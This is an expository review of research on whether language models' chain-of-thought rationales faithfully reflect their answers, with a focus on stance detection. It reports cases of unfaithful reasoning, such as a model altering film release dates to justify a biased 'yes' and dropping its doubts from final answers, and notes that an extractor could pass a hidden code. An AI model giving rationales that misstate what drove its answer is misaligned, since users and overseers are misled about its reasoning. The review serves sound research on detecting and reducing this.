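The most relevant evidence for systems that rely on recall comes from factual questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two names, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". The researchers chose obscure films, people and places, and sampled ten chains of thought for each question.

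A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" to that type of question. The table shows how often this happened and how many of the unfaithful pairs involved facts that changed to suit the answer. All of these models are now old.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of those with changed facts |
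|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 88.2% |

Changed facts were therefore common among the unfaithful pairs but rare overall, appearing in about 7% of all pairs for GPT-4o mini. Some models hardly ever failed the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had only two unfaithful pairs when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering.

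In one example from a separate test, researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another Indian film, *Puratchikkaaran*, and also asked the reverse. Claude answered "yes" all 25 times to the first question and 23 of 25 times to the second. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year, whichever made the answer "yes". When asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* directly, Claude either said it didn't know or gave years from 1987 to 2014. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in about a third of its thinking, but in none of its final responses.

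A chain whose facts change could be wrong but still faithful. The wording of a question could affect which date the model recalls, and that date could then determine the answer.

The researchers give two reasons why this isn't a full explanation. First, among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had consistent facts but different arguments, which a difference in recall can't explain. Second, they could use Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity before it began to reason to partly predict how often it would answer "yes" to a type of question. The best predictor accounted for about 67% of the variation, but they selected it from many.

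In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument did not. The innocent explanation is harder to rule out for these pairs. The researchers find it suspicious that the fact is usually right in one version and wrong in the other, but that could also happen if the wording affects what the model recalls.

A stance system could make the same kind of error with the Urgenda tweet. If a model has little information about Urgenda, it might describe the organization as a climate nonprofit when it leans towards "favor" and as an energy company when it leans towards "against". Either rationale would appear to use background knowledge. Researchers could test for this by changing only the tweet's tone and checking whether the description of Urgenda changes.

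The test would work less well for interpretations than for facts. As the researchers note, subjective questions can have several valid arguments, so a different argument for a different answer isn't necessarily unfaithful.

### Strong and weak first answers

If a lean towards one answer can shape the facts in a chain, its strength should matter. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) preferred an answer before they wrote anything. They used entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If *p_i* is the model's probability for option *i* out of *n*, it is

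$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

If a stance model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the normalized entropy is 0.36, and the model has a strong preference for one label. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.98, and the model has almost no preference.

The most detailed results are for Mistral on CommonsenseQA. When Mistral had a strong preference, its reasoning chains were shorter, gave fewer reasons against the other options and were more likely to support its first answer. When its preference was weak, the final answer depended more on how relevant and explicit the chain was. *CLASH* (2025), which tests models on high-stakes moral dilemmas, similarly found that unsuccessful chains committed early to a wrong judgment more often.

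Wan and colleagues compare this pattern to confirmation bias in people. Their evidence is mostly correlational, and a short chain may just mean that the question was easy. But they also ran a more direct test, in which a second model had to answer using the first model's chain. They selected questions where the chain supported a different answer from the one the second model preferred. The table shows how often the second model followed the chain.

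| Chain from | Answer from | Dataset | Strong preference | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | OLMo | CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| OLMo | Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Mistral | OLMo | SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| OLMo | Mistral | SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |

On SocialIQA, a dataset about social situations, models with a strong preference for one answer still followed a reasoning chain that contradicted it 38% to 51% of the time, so the chain had some influence on their answers.

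Supplying facts may reduce the problem. On StrategyQA, writing a chain of thought raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when the prompt contained them. Llama's gain also grew, from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but OLMo's shrank from 3.5 to 2.6. The supplied facts help to answer the question, unlike the Wikipedia passages that biased stance labels in Nguyen and Kim's experiments.

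### Uncertainty and correctness

The evidence so far suggests that chains have more influence when a model is unsure. But Liu and colleagues found that, for one kind of faithfulness, chains are less faithful in those cases. They measured what share of the answer's dependence on the chain comes from steps that don't logically support the answer. They tested five models on two mathematics datasets and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

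The more uncertain a model was about its answer, the more unfaithful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Uncertainty about the answer had no clear relationship with unfaithfulness measured over the whole chain.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jia and Mu tested whether the chain affects the answer at all, while Liu and colleagues tested which parts of it do. When a model is uncertain, its answer may depend on everything it has written, including remarks it doesn't give as reasons. The label for an ambiguous tweet, for example, might depend on a passing comment about tone as well as on the premise given for it.

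Wan and colleagues report a similar split. Chains of thought that merely confirmed the model's first answer were most common when its preference was strong, while answers that didn't match the chain were more common when its preference was weak. So a model may be more likely to write a post-hoc rationale when it is confident, and to give an answer that its rationale doesn't fully explain when it is uncertain.

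The correlation Liu and colleagues found may be partly an artifact of the measure. If the stated support already makes the answer almost certain, other steps can add little. Their tasks also didn't involve subjective judgments.

Correctness predicted faithfulness much less well. For Qwen3 30B, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than correct ones on both mathematics datasets and somewhat less faithful on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the other models showed no consistent pattern. Researchers who keep only the stance rationales that end in the right label therefore can't assume they have kept the faithful ones.

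## What do experiments on stance data show about the rationales?

Adding reasoning chains to Stance Reasoner's six examples raised LLaMA 65B's score on SemEval by about ten points, so adding them must have changed some of the predicted labels. But the higher score can't establish that the content of the chains changed the labels, which would have to be true for the chains to "steer the final stance", as Song and colleagues write in their survey.

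### What an accuracy gain proves

Asking a model for a reasoning chain changes several things at once. The model writes down facts and inferences, but it also has more text to process before it answers and a format to follow, and it may choose some labels more or less often.

A change in that tendency can be enough to produce a large gain. Suppose a test set has 40 tweets in favor, 40 against and 20 with no stance. Without chains, a cautious model correctly labels 20 tweets "favor" and 20 "against", wrongly gives each of those labels to 5 tweets with no stance, and answers "none" for the other 50. Its average F1 for "favor" and "against" is 61.5. Now suppose that asking for a chain only makes the model less willing to answer "none". It switches 30 of those 50 tweets to "favor" or "against" according to their tone, 15 to each, and gets 9 of each right. The score rises to 72.5, even though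 the model didn't use any of the premises it wrote. (The numbers are invented.)

Extra text can also help when its content is irrelevant. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports on small models trained from scratch on problems whose reasoning steps a program can check. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps. These problems were not stance data, but Yuan and colleagues did train student models on tweets. Those models benefited from rationales only when they didn't have to write one before the label, so the benefit can't have come from writing out the reasoning first.

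Deleting or scrambling a chain can cause the opposite problem by making its content look more important than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to step into a conversation. Disrupting the format of the reasoning alone changed the models' behavior, so counting changed answers greatly overestimated how much the models relied on the content. When the researchers compared part of the reasoning with neutral filler, they found a modest but reliable effect of the content in the base model.

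Taranukhin and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning chains. A third prompt, with equally long premises from unrelated tweets, would have shown how much of the ten-point difference depended on the premises' content.

### IRIS and its highlighted spans

IRIS, the system that Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella introduced in *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025), takes part of its rationale directly from the text. It works in four steps:

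1. Llama 3.1 8B copies out every span (a run of words) that could suggest a favorable, opposing or neutral stance. It also writes a few lines about the language of the post, such as how much empathy or absolutism it contains.
2. A ranking model built for document search compares each span with three collections of posts, one for each stance, and gives the span three scores that add up to 1.
3. The program treats a span as relevant to a stance if its score for that stance is more than 0.3 above the next highest. It then selects three relevant spans, aiming for a mix of stances.
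4. A trained classifier predicts a stance from each selected span, combined with Llama's lines about the language. The majority wins, and a tie counts as neutral.

The classifier learns from labeled examples about other targets. With half of VAST's training data, IRIS scored 85.6 on unseen topics, while Llama 3.1 scored 63.0 when prompted without examples.

The researchers work through a reader's comment about Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Supreme Court justice who had publicly criticized Donald Trump. The annotators labeled the comment "against" Ginsburg, but Llama alone labeled it "neutral". IRIS selected three spans:

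| Span | Favor | Against | Neutral | Predicted stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not find Justice Ginsburg's comments any less dignified" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Favor |
| "less dignified than if one of the more conservative justices were to condemn" Clinton's trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Against |
| A sentence stating that the court loses dignity when justices enter politics | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Against |

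The vote correctly gives "against", but the spans explain the comment poorly, even though every word in them comes from the text. The first two overlap in a sentence meaning that Ginsburg's remarks are no less dignified than a conservative justice's attack on Clinton would be. Neither span preserves that meaning, because the first leaves out the comparison and sounds like a defense of Ginsburg, while the second leaves out the "not" and sounds like criticism.

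Without the third span, the vote would be tied and the label would be "neutral". The rule requires a margin above 0.30, and this span's margin is exactly 0.30, although the printed scores may be rounded.

Llama's lines about the language include the plainly false claim that the comment's author "argues for justices to speak out and take action". The author complains about justices doing so.

IRIS connects its rationales to the label more tightly than KIRP does, because its final classifier doesn't receive the whole text. But Llama wrote its lines after processing the whole text, and the classifier receives them with every span. In this example, the lines also state that the post criticizes Ginsburg's comments, so the classifier could infer "against" from them and ignore the spans. A version with neither these lines nor the final classifier still scored 83.1 on VAST. The spans therefore contain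 enough information for most labels, but the score doesn't show which part the complete system relies on.

### Do the spans match what people highlight?

Before building the ranking step, the researchers tested whether Llama could explain its own stance labels. They took 100 posts, including some Llama had labeled incorrectly, and asked it for the span that best explained each label it had given. Annotators marked the rationale in the same posts. Compared with the annotators' rationales, Llama's spans had a token-level F1 of only 0.617. A model would get a similar score if annotators highlighted 10 words and it highlighted 6, with 5 in common, since precision would be 0.83, recall 0.50 and F1 0.625.

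This score measures plausibility, since it compares Llama's span with what people found convincing. Suppose Llama wrongly labels a post "favor" because it contains the word "proud", and gives "proud" as its span. The explanation is faithful, but it would score zero if the annotators had instead marked the words that support the correct label. Some of Llama's mismatches could be like this.

IRIS scored 0.859 on the same 100 posts. The comparison isn't quite even, because Llama had to pick one best span while IRIS could return several. The score also doesn't show that IRIS used the words people would use. In one of the paper's examples, IRIS correctly labeled a comment about the age of childbirth "neutral", but its spans repeated one another and missed the justification that annotators considered most relevant.

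Three master's students then rated IRIS's rationales from 1 to 5:

| Rationale from IRIS | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans from the text | 4.23 | 3.55 | 4.36 | 3.49 |
| Lines about the language | 4.35 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.37 |

The students didn't rate Llama's own choice of spans, so the table covers only IRIS. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness usually refer to tests that remove words and measure the change in the model's output. Here they are the students' opinions about how well a rationale justifies the label and how much of the relevant material it covers. The faithfulness rating is the hardest to interpret because the students had to judge whether a rationale matched the model's true reasoning, which they couldn't observe. Removing the selected spans and running IRIS again would have tested faithfulness more directly.

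*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) illustrates why agreement with people is a poor substitute for such a test. The researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and counted the edit as faithful if it did. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but less faithful. Larger models improved in both plausibility and faithfulness, so the two can rise together, but they don't always.

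### B-CARE: judging evidence with the label hidden

B-CARE is the system in which Sabbaghan and Caragea used Llama 3.3 70B, the verifier, to find mistakes in the labels of another model, the classifier. If *E_c* is the verifier's rating of the evidence for label *c*, from 0 to 3, and *ŷ* is the classifier's label, the risk that the classifier is wrong is

$$R(x) = \max_{c \neq \hat{y}} E_c(x) - E_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

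Suppose the verifier rates the evidence in the Urgenda tweet as 2 for "favor", 0 for "against" and 1 for "none". The risk is 2 − 1 = 1 if the classifier answered "none", and 1 − 2 = −1 if it answered "favor". A person who can check only some of the labels would start with those that have the highest risk.

The risks separated wrong labels from correct ones slightly better when the verifier didn't see the classifier's label (mean AUROC 0.735) than when an extra line in the prompt revealed it (0.710). Hiding the label gave a higher AUROC in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, by between 0.006 and 0.053, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of them.

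Twelve out of twelve is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the results aren't independent. The three classifiers labeled the same texts, and the hidden-label version used the same ratings for all three. Sabbaghan and Caragea also didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons.

Still, one would expect this result if showing the verifier a label makes it more likely to find evidence for that label. If the verifier were shown the classifier's answer of "none" for the Urgenda tweet, it might raise its rating for "none" from 1 to 2. The risk would then fall from 1 to 0, and a probable mistake would move down the list. The mean AUROC was lower still, at 0.638, when the verifier rated directly whether the displayed label was correct, though that prompt asked for one rating instead of one for each label.

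Alternatively, any label in the prompt might distract the verifier. Revealing a randomly chosen label would help separate the two explanations, but Sabbaghan and Caragea describe such a control without reporting its result. A lower AUROC also doesn't show which ratings changed, so it would help to know whether the displayed label's own rating went up.

The experiment doesn't test whether a model's own rationale is faithful. The classifiers (Phi-4, Mistral Small and Gemma 3) output only a label, and the verifier is a different model that outputs numbers and is told not to explain them. In the closest comparison, each classifier, rather than the verifier, rated the evidence without seeing its earlier label, but it still gave no reasons for that label. The mean AUROC was only 0.638, possibly because a model that misinterprets a tweet once will misinterpret it again when it rates the evidence.

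*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, in which models judge how persuasive an image is. After the models were trained on rationales that another model had written to fit known labels, their own rationales agreed with their decisions 99.1% of the time. But they responded to changes in the relevant visual evidence 65.7% of the time, down from 75.1% before training. Rationales can therefore match a model's decisions even when the model has come to depend less on the evidence they cite.

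### How errors change with difficulty

Models also seem to make different mistakes on easy and difficult texts. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, measure difficulty by having GPT-4o mini score seven properties of each text and target from 0 to 4:

- how hidden the target is
- how far the text strays from the target
- how indirectly the author expresses the stance
- how much background knowledge a reader needs
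- how much the text depends on a missing conversation
- how debatable the correct label is
- how much the sentiment differs from the stance

If the scores are *d*₁ to *d*₇, the difficulty index is

$$\mathrm{SICI} = 0.65\cdot\frac{\mathrm{mean}(d_1,\dots,d_7)}{4} + 0.35\cdot\frac{\max(d_1,\dots,d_7)}{4}$$

The second part ensures one severe obstacle counts even if the text is otherwise simple. For the tweet about Clinton's husband, the scores might be 3, 0, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.43 and the maximum is 3, so the index is 0.49, around the middle of the scale.

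The table shows how GPT-4o mini's labels on SemEval changed with the index.

| Difficulty index | Labeled "against" | Labeled "none" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61.1% | 1.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 61.4% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70.0% | 16.8% | 57.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 66.8% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43.4% | 54.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23.4% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

Niu and Zhang describe this as a shift from labeling too many tweets "against" to falling back on "none". The overuse of "against" is less obvious from the table, because 57% of the SemEval test tweets really are against their target, though the share labeled "against" reaches 81% for tweets with an index between 0.3 and 0.4. The shift to "none" is clearer, since the model gave that label to 68 of the 87 "against" tweets with an index of at least 0.7. GPT-4o, a stronger model, answered "none" even more often between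 0.7 and 0.8, in 84% of cases.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the tweet counts in the paper's table add up to more than the 1,249 in the test set, and the paper gives two different sizes for the hardest group. The index scores also come from a language model. Two other models gave similar scores on a sample of 200 texts, but people haven't checked the scores. The index only weakly predicts whether the label for a single text will be correct (a correlation of −0.24).

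On VAST, annotators labeled 250 of the 288 hardest examples "none". A model could justify "none" on either dataset by pointing out that the text doesn't discuss the target. This would usually be a fair description on VAST, but on SemEval it would often mean that the model had missed an implication. That could be what happened when Stance Reasoner's premise that an author is "in favor of truth" led to "none" for a tweet labeled against feminism. Niu and Zhang analyzed only labels, so they didn't test what the rationales would look like.

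### Gains that come from using different labels

Niu and Zhang also tried to improve the labels of 187 hard SemEval tweets with additional reasoning, knowledge and debate. None of the methods beat a direct request for the label:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 58.3% |
| Vote over several outputs | 58.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | 57.8% |
| Breaking down the target | 55.1% |
| Self-reflection | 50.8% |
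| Solved examples | 47.1% |
| Debate between agents | 47.1% |
| Debate between "cultural camps" | 31.0% |

Even the direct request wasn't much better than always answering "none". That strategy would score 50.8% if the paper's other counts describe the same 187 tweets, because 95 of them have no stance. The debate between cultural camps did badly because it produced "favor" 105 times, although only five tweets were in favor of their target.

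Across all the texts, however, extra reasoning appeared to help. Using a chain of thought only for texts above 0.6 raised the three-label F1 from 59.2 to 61.3, and choosing among three special prompts raised it to 63.0. Niu and Zhang attribute these gains to changes in how often the model used each label. The prompt that asked about the text's scope produced "none" in 92% of the cases where the system used it, although "none" was the correct label in only 46%. The extra "none" labels offset the model's overuse of "against" across the full set, but accuracy on the hardest texts fell. Someone who saw only the overall score could easily conclude that the model's reasoning had improved.

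### Two good rationales for opposite labels

Some texts are hard to classify because they have more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, the tweet about women who spend "too much time out of the kitchen" ends with the hashtag #feminist. One rationale could be that the author is repeating a sexist stereotype and using the hashtag to mock feminists, so the stance is against the feminist movement. Another could be that the author is a feminist exaggerating the stereotype to ridicule it, so the stance is in favor.

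Both rationales fit the tweet's wording and lead logically to their labels. To choose between them, a reader would need to know who wrote the tweet or what it was replying to. The reader therefore can't tell which label is right by judging how convincing the rationale is. Huang and colleagues routinely had a model argue for every possible label, and with a sarcastic tweet it could do so without overstating the evidence.

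Comparing highlighted words doesn't help either. A person who takes the kitchen tweet literally and one who takes it as sarcasm would probably highlight the same phrases, about the kitchen and being "over opinionated". They disagree about the author's tone, which no span of the tweet states, so a model could match an annotator's highlighting perfectly and still give the opposite label.

A rationale can be faithful or unfaithful even when the tweet has no definite correct label. Whatever the tweet's author meant, a rationale that cites sarcasm is faithful if the model chose "favor" because it treated the tweet as sarcastic, and unfaithful if the model chose it only because #feminist often appears in supportive tweets.

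Taranukhin and colleagues suggest changing the task so that a model can give several interpretations, each with its own reasoning. This would make the ambiguity visible, but researchers would still have to test whether each interpretation led to its label. The way a dataset is built can also hide this ambiguity. Huang and colleagues discarded Japanese tweets that were too simple for annotators to determine the stance and required almost perfect agreement on each topic. Results on such data are a poor guide to how models handle tweets that reasonable people interpret differently.

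### The missing causal test

The most direct test would be to change what a chain states about a tweet and see whether the label changes to match. Five searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no such test on a stance dataset, but they didn't cover the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. The closest match was RFEval, the benchmark from Han and colleagues, which doesn't include stance detection.

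*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) offers a useful model for a test on tweets. The researchers change a premise so that it should lead to a particular new answer, and they count only switches to that answer. Other switches could occur simply because the altered chain is damaged or confusing, which should not favor the answer that the new premise implies.

For example, researchers could take 100 sarcastic tweets that a model has labeled "favor" and replace "the author is being sarcastic" with "the author is serious", after removing any conclusion that names the stance. Suppose 40 labels change, 30 of them to "against". In a control where neutral filler replaces the original sentence, 12 labels change, 4 of them to "against". The best estimate of the new premise's effect is then 30 − 4 = 26 tweets out of 100, well below the 40 that a simple count of changed labels would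 give. (These numbers are invented.)

Ambiguous tweets such as the kitchen tweet would suit this test better than the Urgenda tweet, where a model trained on facts about the organization could reject a false premise. Nothing in the kitchen tweet contradicts either interpretation, so the model should be less likely to ignore the new one. But a chain of thought probably influences the answer more when a tweet is ambiguous than when it is openly hostile, so researchers would need to test both kinds before drawing conclusions about stance rationales in general.

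## Can design or training make rationales more faithful?

Editing a finished rationale can reveal whether the label depended on it. Some researchers try to guarantee that dependence by building systems whose last step receives only the rationale. Others train models to write rationales that mention what changed their answers. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from tasks other than stance detection.

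### Classifiers that receive only the rationale

In a select-then-predict system, an extractor picks words from the text, and a classifier trained only on such extracts gives the label. For the Urgenda tweet, the extractor might select only "exciting" and "@urgenda". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, call these systems inherently faithful because the classifier can't use words it never receives. KIRP's classifier, by contrast, also receives the tweet itself.

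They tested two such systems on classifying the sentiment of reviews. HardKuma trains the extractor and the classifier together, and the extractor learns which words to hide. FRESH first trains a BERT classifier on full texts, then scores how much each word contributes to that classifier's prediction, keeps the highest-scoring words, and trains a second BERT on those words alone.

The table compares each system's F1 with that of a similar network trained on full texts. For HardKuma, that network is an LSTM, an older type. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The FRESH scores use the word-scoring method that did best in most cases.

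| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 87.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Yelp | SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

When the training and test reviews came from the same collection, the restriction lowered scores by 2.4 to 5.4 points on these three datasets. The drop varied much more when they came from different collections. With training on Yelp and testing on SST, FRESH lost 27.5 points, and even the best of the other scoring methods lost 17. Across 12 such transfers, including some between Amazon product categories, HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text counterpart in nine cases, and FRESH did not differ significantly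 from its own in five. However, each score is an average of only five runs, so the significance test could easily miss a moderate difference.

The extracts can be very short. On IMDB, HardKuma kept 1.9% of the words, which is about four words from a 200-word review.

An extract can't contain background knowledge, which is a drawback for zero-shot stance detection. If the extractor passes on "@urgenda", the classifier still needs background knowledge of what Urgenda does, or it has to guess. The reader can see which word the classifier used but can't tell which fact about Urgenda it relied on, if any.

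The extractor may also choose the wrong words for a new target. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example of a musical instrument review, "Work great and sound good". Models trained on music and instrument reviews gave more weight to "sound good", while one trained on groceries focused on "Work great". An extractor trained on other stance targets might similarly prefer "exciting" to "@urgenda". (IRIS selects spans too, but its classifier also receives a language model's comments on the whole text.)

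Highlighting words after an ordinary classifier has given its label avoids the loss in accuracy, but the faithfulness of the highlights is hard to check on unfamiliar data. In one transfer between Amazon categories, randomly chosen words scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, at least as high as three of the five highlighting methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend comparing every such score with the score for random words.

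### Separating selection from inference

Selection-Inference (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applies a similar restriction to written reasoning. It prompts a language model separately for two steps. In the selection step, the model receives a question and a list of statements, and picks the few it needs next. In the inference step, it receives only those statements, without the question, and writes one new statement that follows from them. The program adds the new statement to the list and repeats both steps.

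For the Urgenda tweet, the selection step might pick "The author is excited about a development at Urgenda" and "Urgenda campaigns for climate action". The inference step would then write "The author welcomes progress by a climate group", and another round could connect this to the target. Because the inference step doesn't receive the original tweet, it can't use the tone of the rest of the tweet.

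Creswell and colleagues designed the method for logic problems, where the prompt already contains the necessary facts. In zero-shot stance detection, the main difficulty is that the prompt lacks these facts. A language model could list them, but if the tweet is in its context, it may produce facts that support the label it is already likely to predict.

### Matching texts to logical schemas

*Induce, Align, Predict* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIRF, a stance detection system whose final classifier works from a graph of a language model's reasoning.

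CIRF first collects schemas, which are general patterns of argument, without needing stance labels. Given a text and a target, GPT-3.5 writes its reasoning in first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some members of a group. It then rewrites the reasoning in several equivalent ways, summarizes what the versions have in common as a template, and groups similar templates into schemas.

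One of the paper's examples is an argument about robots:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{robot}(x) \rightarrow (\text{helps humans}(x) \rightarrow (\text{must be safe}(x) \wedge \text{requires testing}(x)))\big) \rightarrow \text{recommend regulation}$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". In words, if every robot that helps humans must be safe and needs testing, then regulation is advisable. The general version is

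$$\forall x\,\big((\text{is target}(x) \wedge \text{meets condition}(x)) \rightarrow \text{entails consequence}(x)\big) \rightarrow \text{policy action}$$

This template could also fit an argument about self-driving cars or food additives. But "policy action" covers both introducing a regulation and abolishing one, so the template alone can't separate "favor" from "against". The classifier has to get the direction of the argument from the details of the new text.

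To label a new text, the language model again writes its reasoning as logic, and the program turns this into a graph. Each node is a predicate such as "prevents harm", and each link is a relation such as implication or negation. A trained network compares the area around each node with small pieces of the schemas, called filters. If $\phi_i(v)$ is the strength of the match between node *v* and filter *i*, the score for schema *j*, which has $n_j$ filters, is

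$$S_j = \sum_{v}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\phi_i(v)$$

Suppose a graph has two nodes and a schema has two filters. If one node matches the filters at 0.8 and 0.4 and the other at 0.6 and 0.2, the node averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the schema's score is their sum, 1.0. The network keeps the highest-scoring schemas and predicts the label from how well the graph matches their filters. It learns to do this from labeled examples about other targets.

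The table gives F1 on stance data for three language models, alone and with CIRF. The SemEval scores are averages over three targets and the COVID-19-Stance scores over four.

| Language model | SemEval, alone | SemEval, CIRF | VAST, alone | VAST, CIRF | COVID-19-Stance, alone | COVID-19-Stance, CIRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 65.1 | 80.9 | 59.3 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
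| GPT-4o | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 83.4 |

CIRF scored higher in every comparison, so there is no sign that replacing the text with a graph lowers accuracy. However, the comparison is uneven because CIRF's network was trained on labeled stance data and the language models alone were not. CIRF needs little of this data, and with GPT-3.5 it still scored 80.7 when trained on a tenth of the VAST training set, about 400 examples. CIRF's gains were smaller with GPT-4o, between 0.9 and 2.8 points.

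Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test faithfulness. Removing the schemas was among the most damaging changes they tried, but changing the number of schemas generally moved the scores by less than a point, so it is unclear how much the particular schemas matched to a text explain its label.

A more direct test could use the paper's worked example, a text that supports police body cameras but raises a possible concern about cost. The text's graph matches ideas such as "prevents harm" and "mitigates risks". Researchers could change "prevents harm" to "causes harm" in the graph and see whether the label moves away from "favor".

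### How selecting the facts can settle the label

In each of these systems, an earlier component still has access to the whole text. FRESH's extractor picks words by their contribution to a prediction the first BERT has already made. CIRF's language model has both the text and the target when it writes its logic, and the robot argument ends with "recommend regulation". If the target were the regulation of robots, the classifier could take the label from that conclusion and ignore the premises.

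HardKuma's extractor has no label to copy, but its training rewards it for helping the classifier. In principle, it could learn a code, such as passing on a comma for negative reviews and a period for positive ones. The classifier's output would then depend entirely on the extract, but a reader couldn't learn from the extract why the review is negative.

The formula for Stance Reasoner's label included the input *x* in both factors. If the last step receives only the rationale *r*, the formula becomes

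$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid r)$$

The second factor no longer contains *x*, but the first still does, so anything in the input can affect the label by changing which rationale the system selects.

In an example with invented numbers, a selector labels the ambiguous kitchen tweet "the author repeats a sexist stereotype" half of the time and "the author parodies a sexist stereotype" the other half. The classifier outputs "against" with a probability of 0.9 after the first statement and 0.1 after the second. The overall probability of "against" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

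Now a professor's opinion that the stance is "against" appears in the selector's prompt, and the selector picks the first statement 90% of the time. The probability of "against" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The classifier never received the professor's opinion, and the selected statement did influence its label. But a reader who sees only that statement wouldn't know why the system chose it over the other one.

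Restricting the last step can therefore guarantee that the rationale influences the label, but the rationale may still omit what shaped it. It would help to test the selector separately by adding a cue to its prompt and counting how often it selects different facts.

### Training a model to be predictable

Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) lets the model use the whole input. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for writing chains of thought from which a second model can predict the first model's answer to an altered question.

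Suppose the prompt contains "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model writes a chain and answers A. A second model, the simulator, receives the prompt, the chain and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the professor's opinion. The researchers also run the first model on that altered prompt, so they know the true result. If *x*, *r* and *y* are the original prompt, chain and answer, *x′* is the altered prompt and *y′* is the model's actual answer to it, the score from simulator *g* is

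$$F = \mathbb{1}\big[g(x, r, y, x') = y'\big]$$

A chain that attributes the answer to the professor's opinion helps the simulator predict correctly if the opinion did change the answer, but misleads it if the model would have answered A anyway. The model therefore can't do well by attributing its answer to the cue every time. The training also doesn't discourage the model from following the professor, as long as its chain makes this clear.

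Another simulator attempts the same prediction without the chain. Hase and Potts compare the two predictions to see whether the chain helped or misled the first simulator, and weight the training examples accordingly.

When a chain fails, the model rewrites it to state openly that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes. Training then makes successful chains (*r*⁺) more likely and failed ones (*r*⁻) less likely. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss is

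$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where *R* is the example's weight. The training data also include ordinary answers to the altered prompts, which help to keep those answers stable.

In a separate version of the training, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The researchers kept only questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so the simulator couldn't predict the model's answer by answering the question itself and had to use the chain.

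### What improved and what did not

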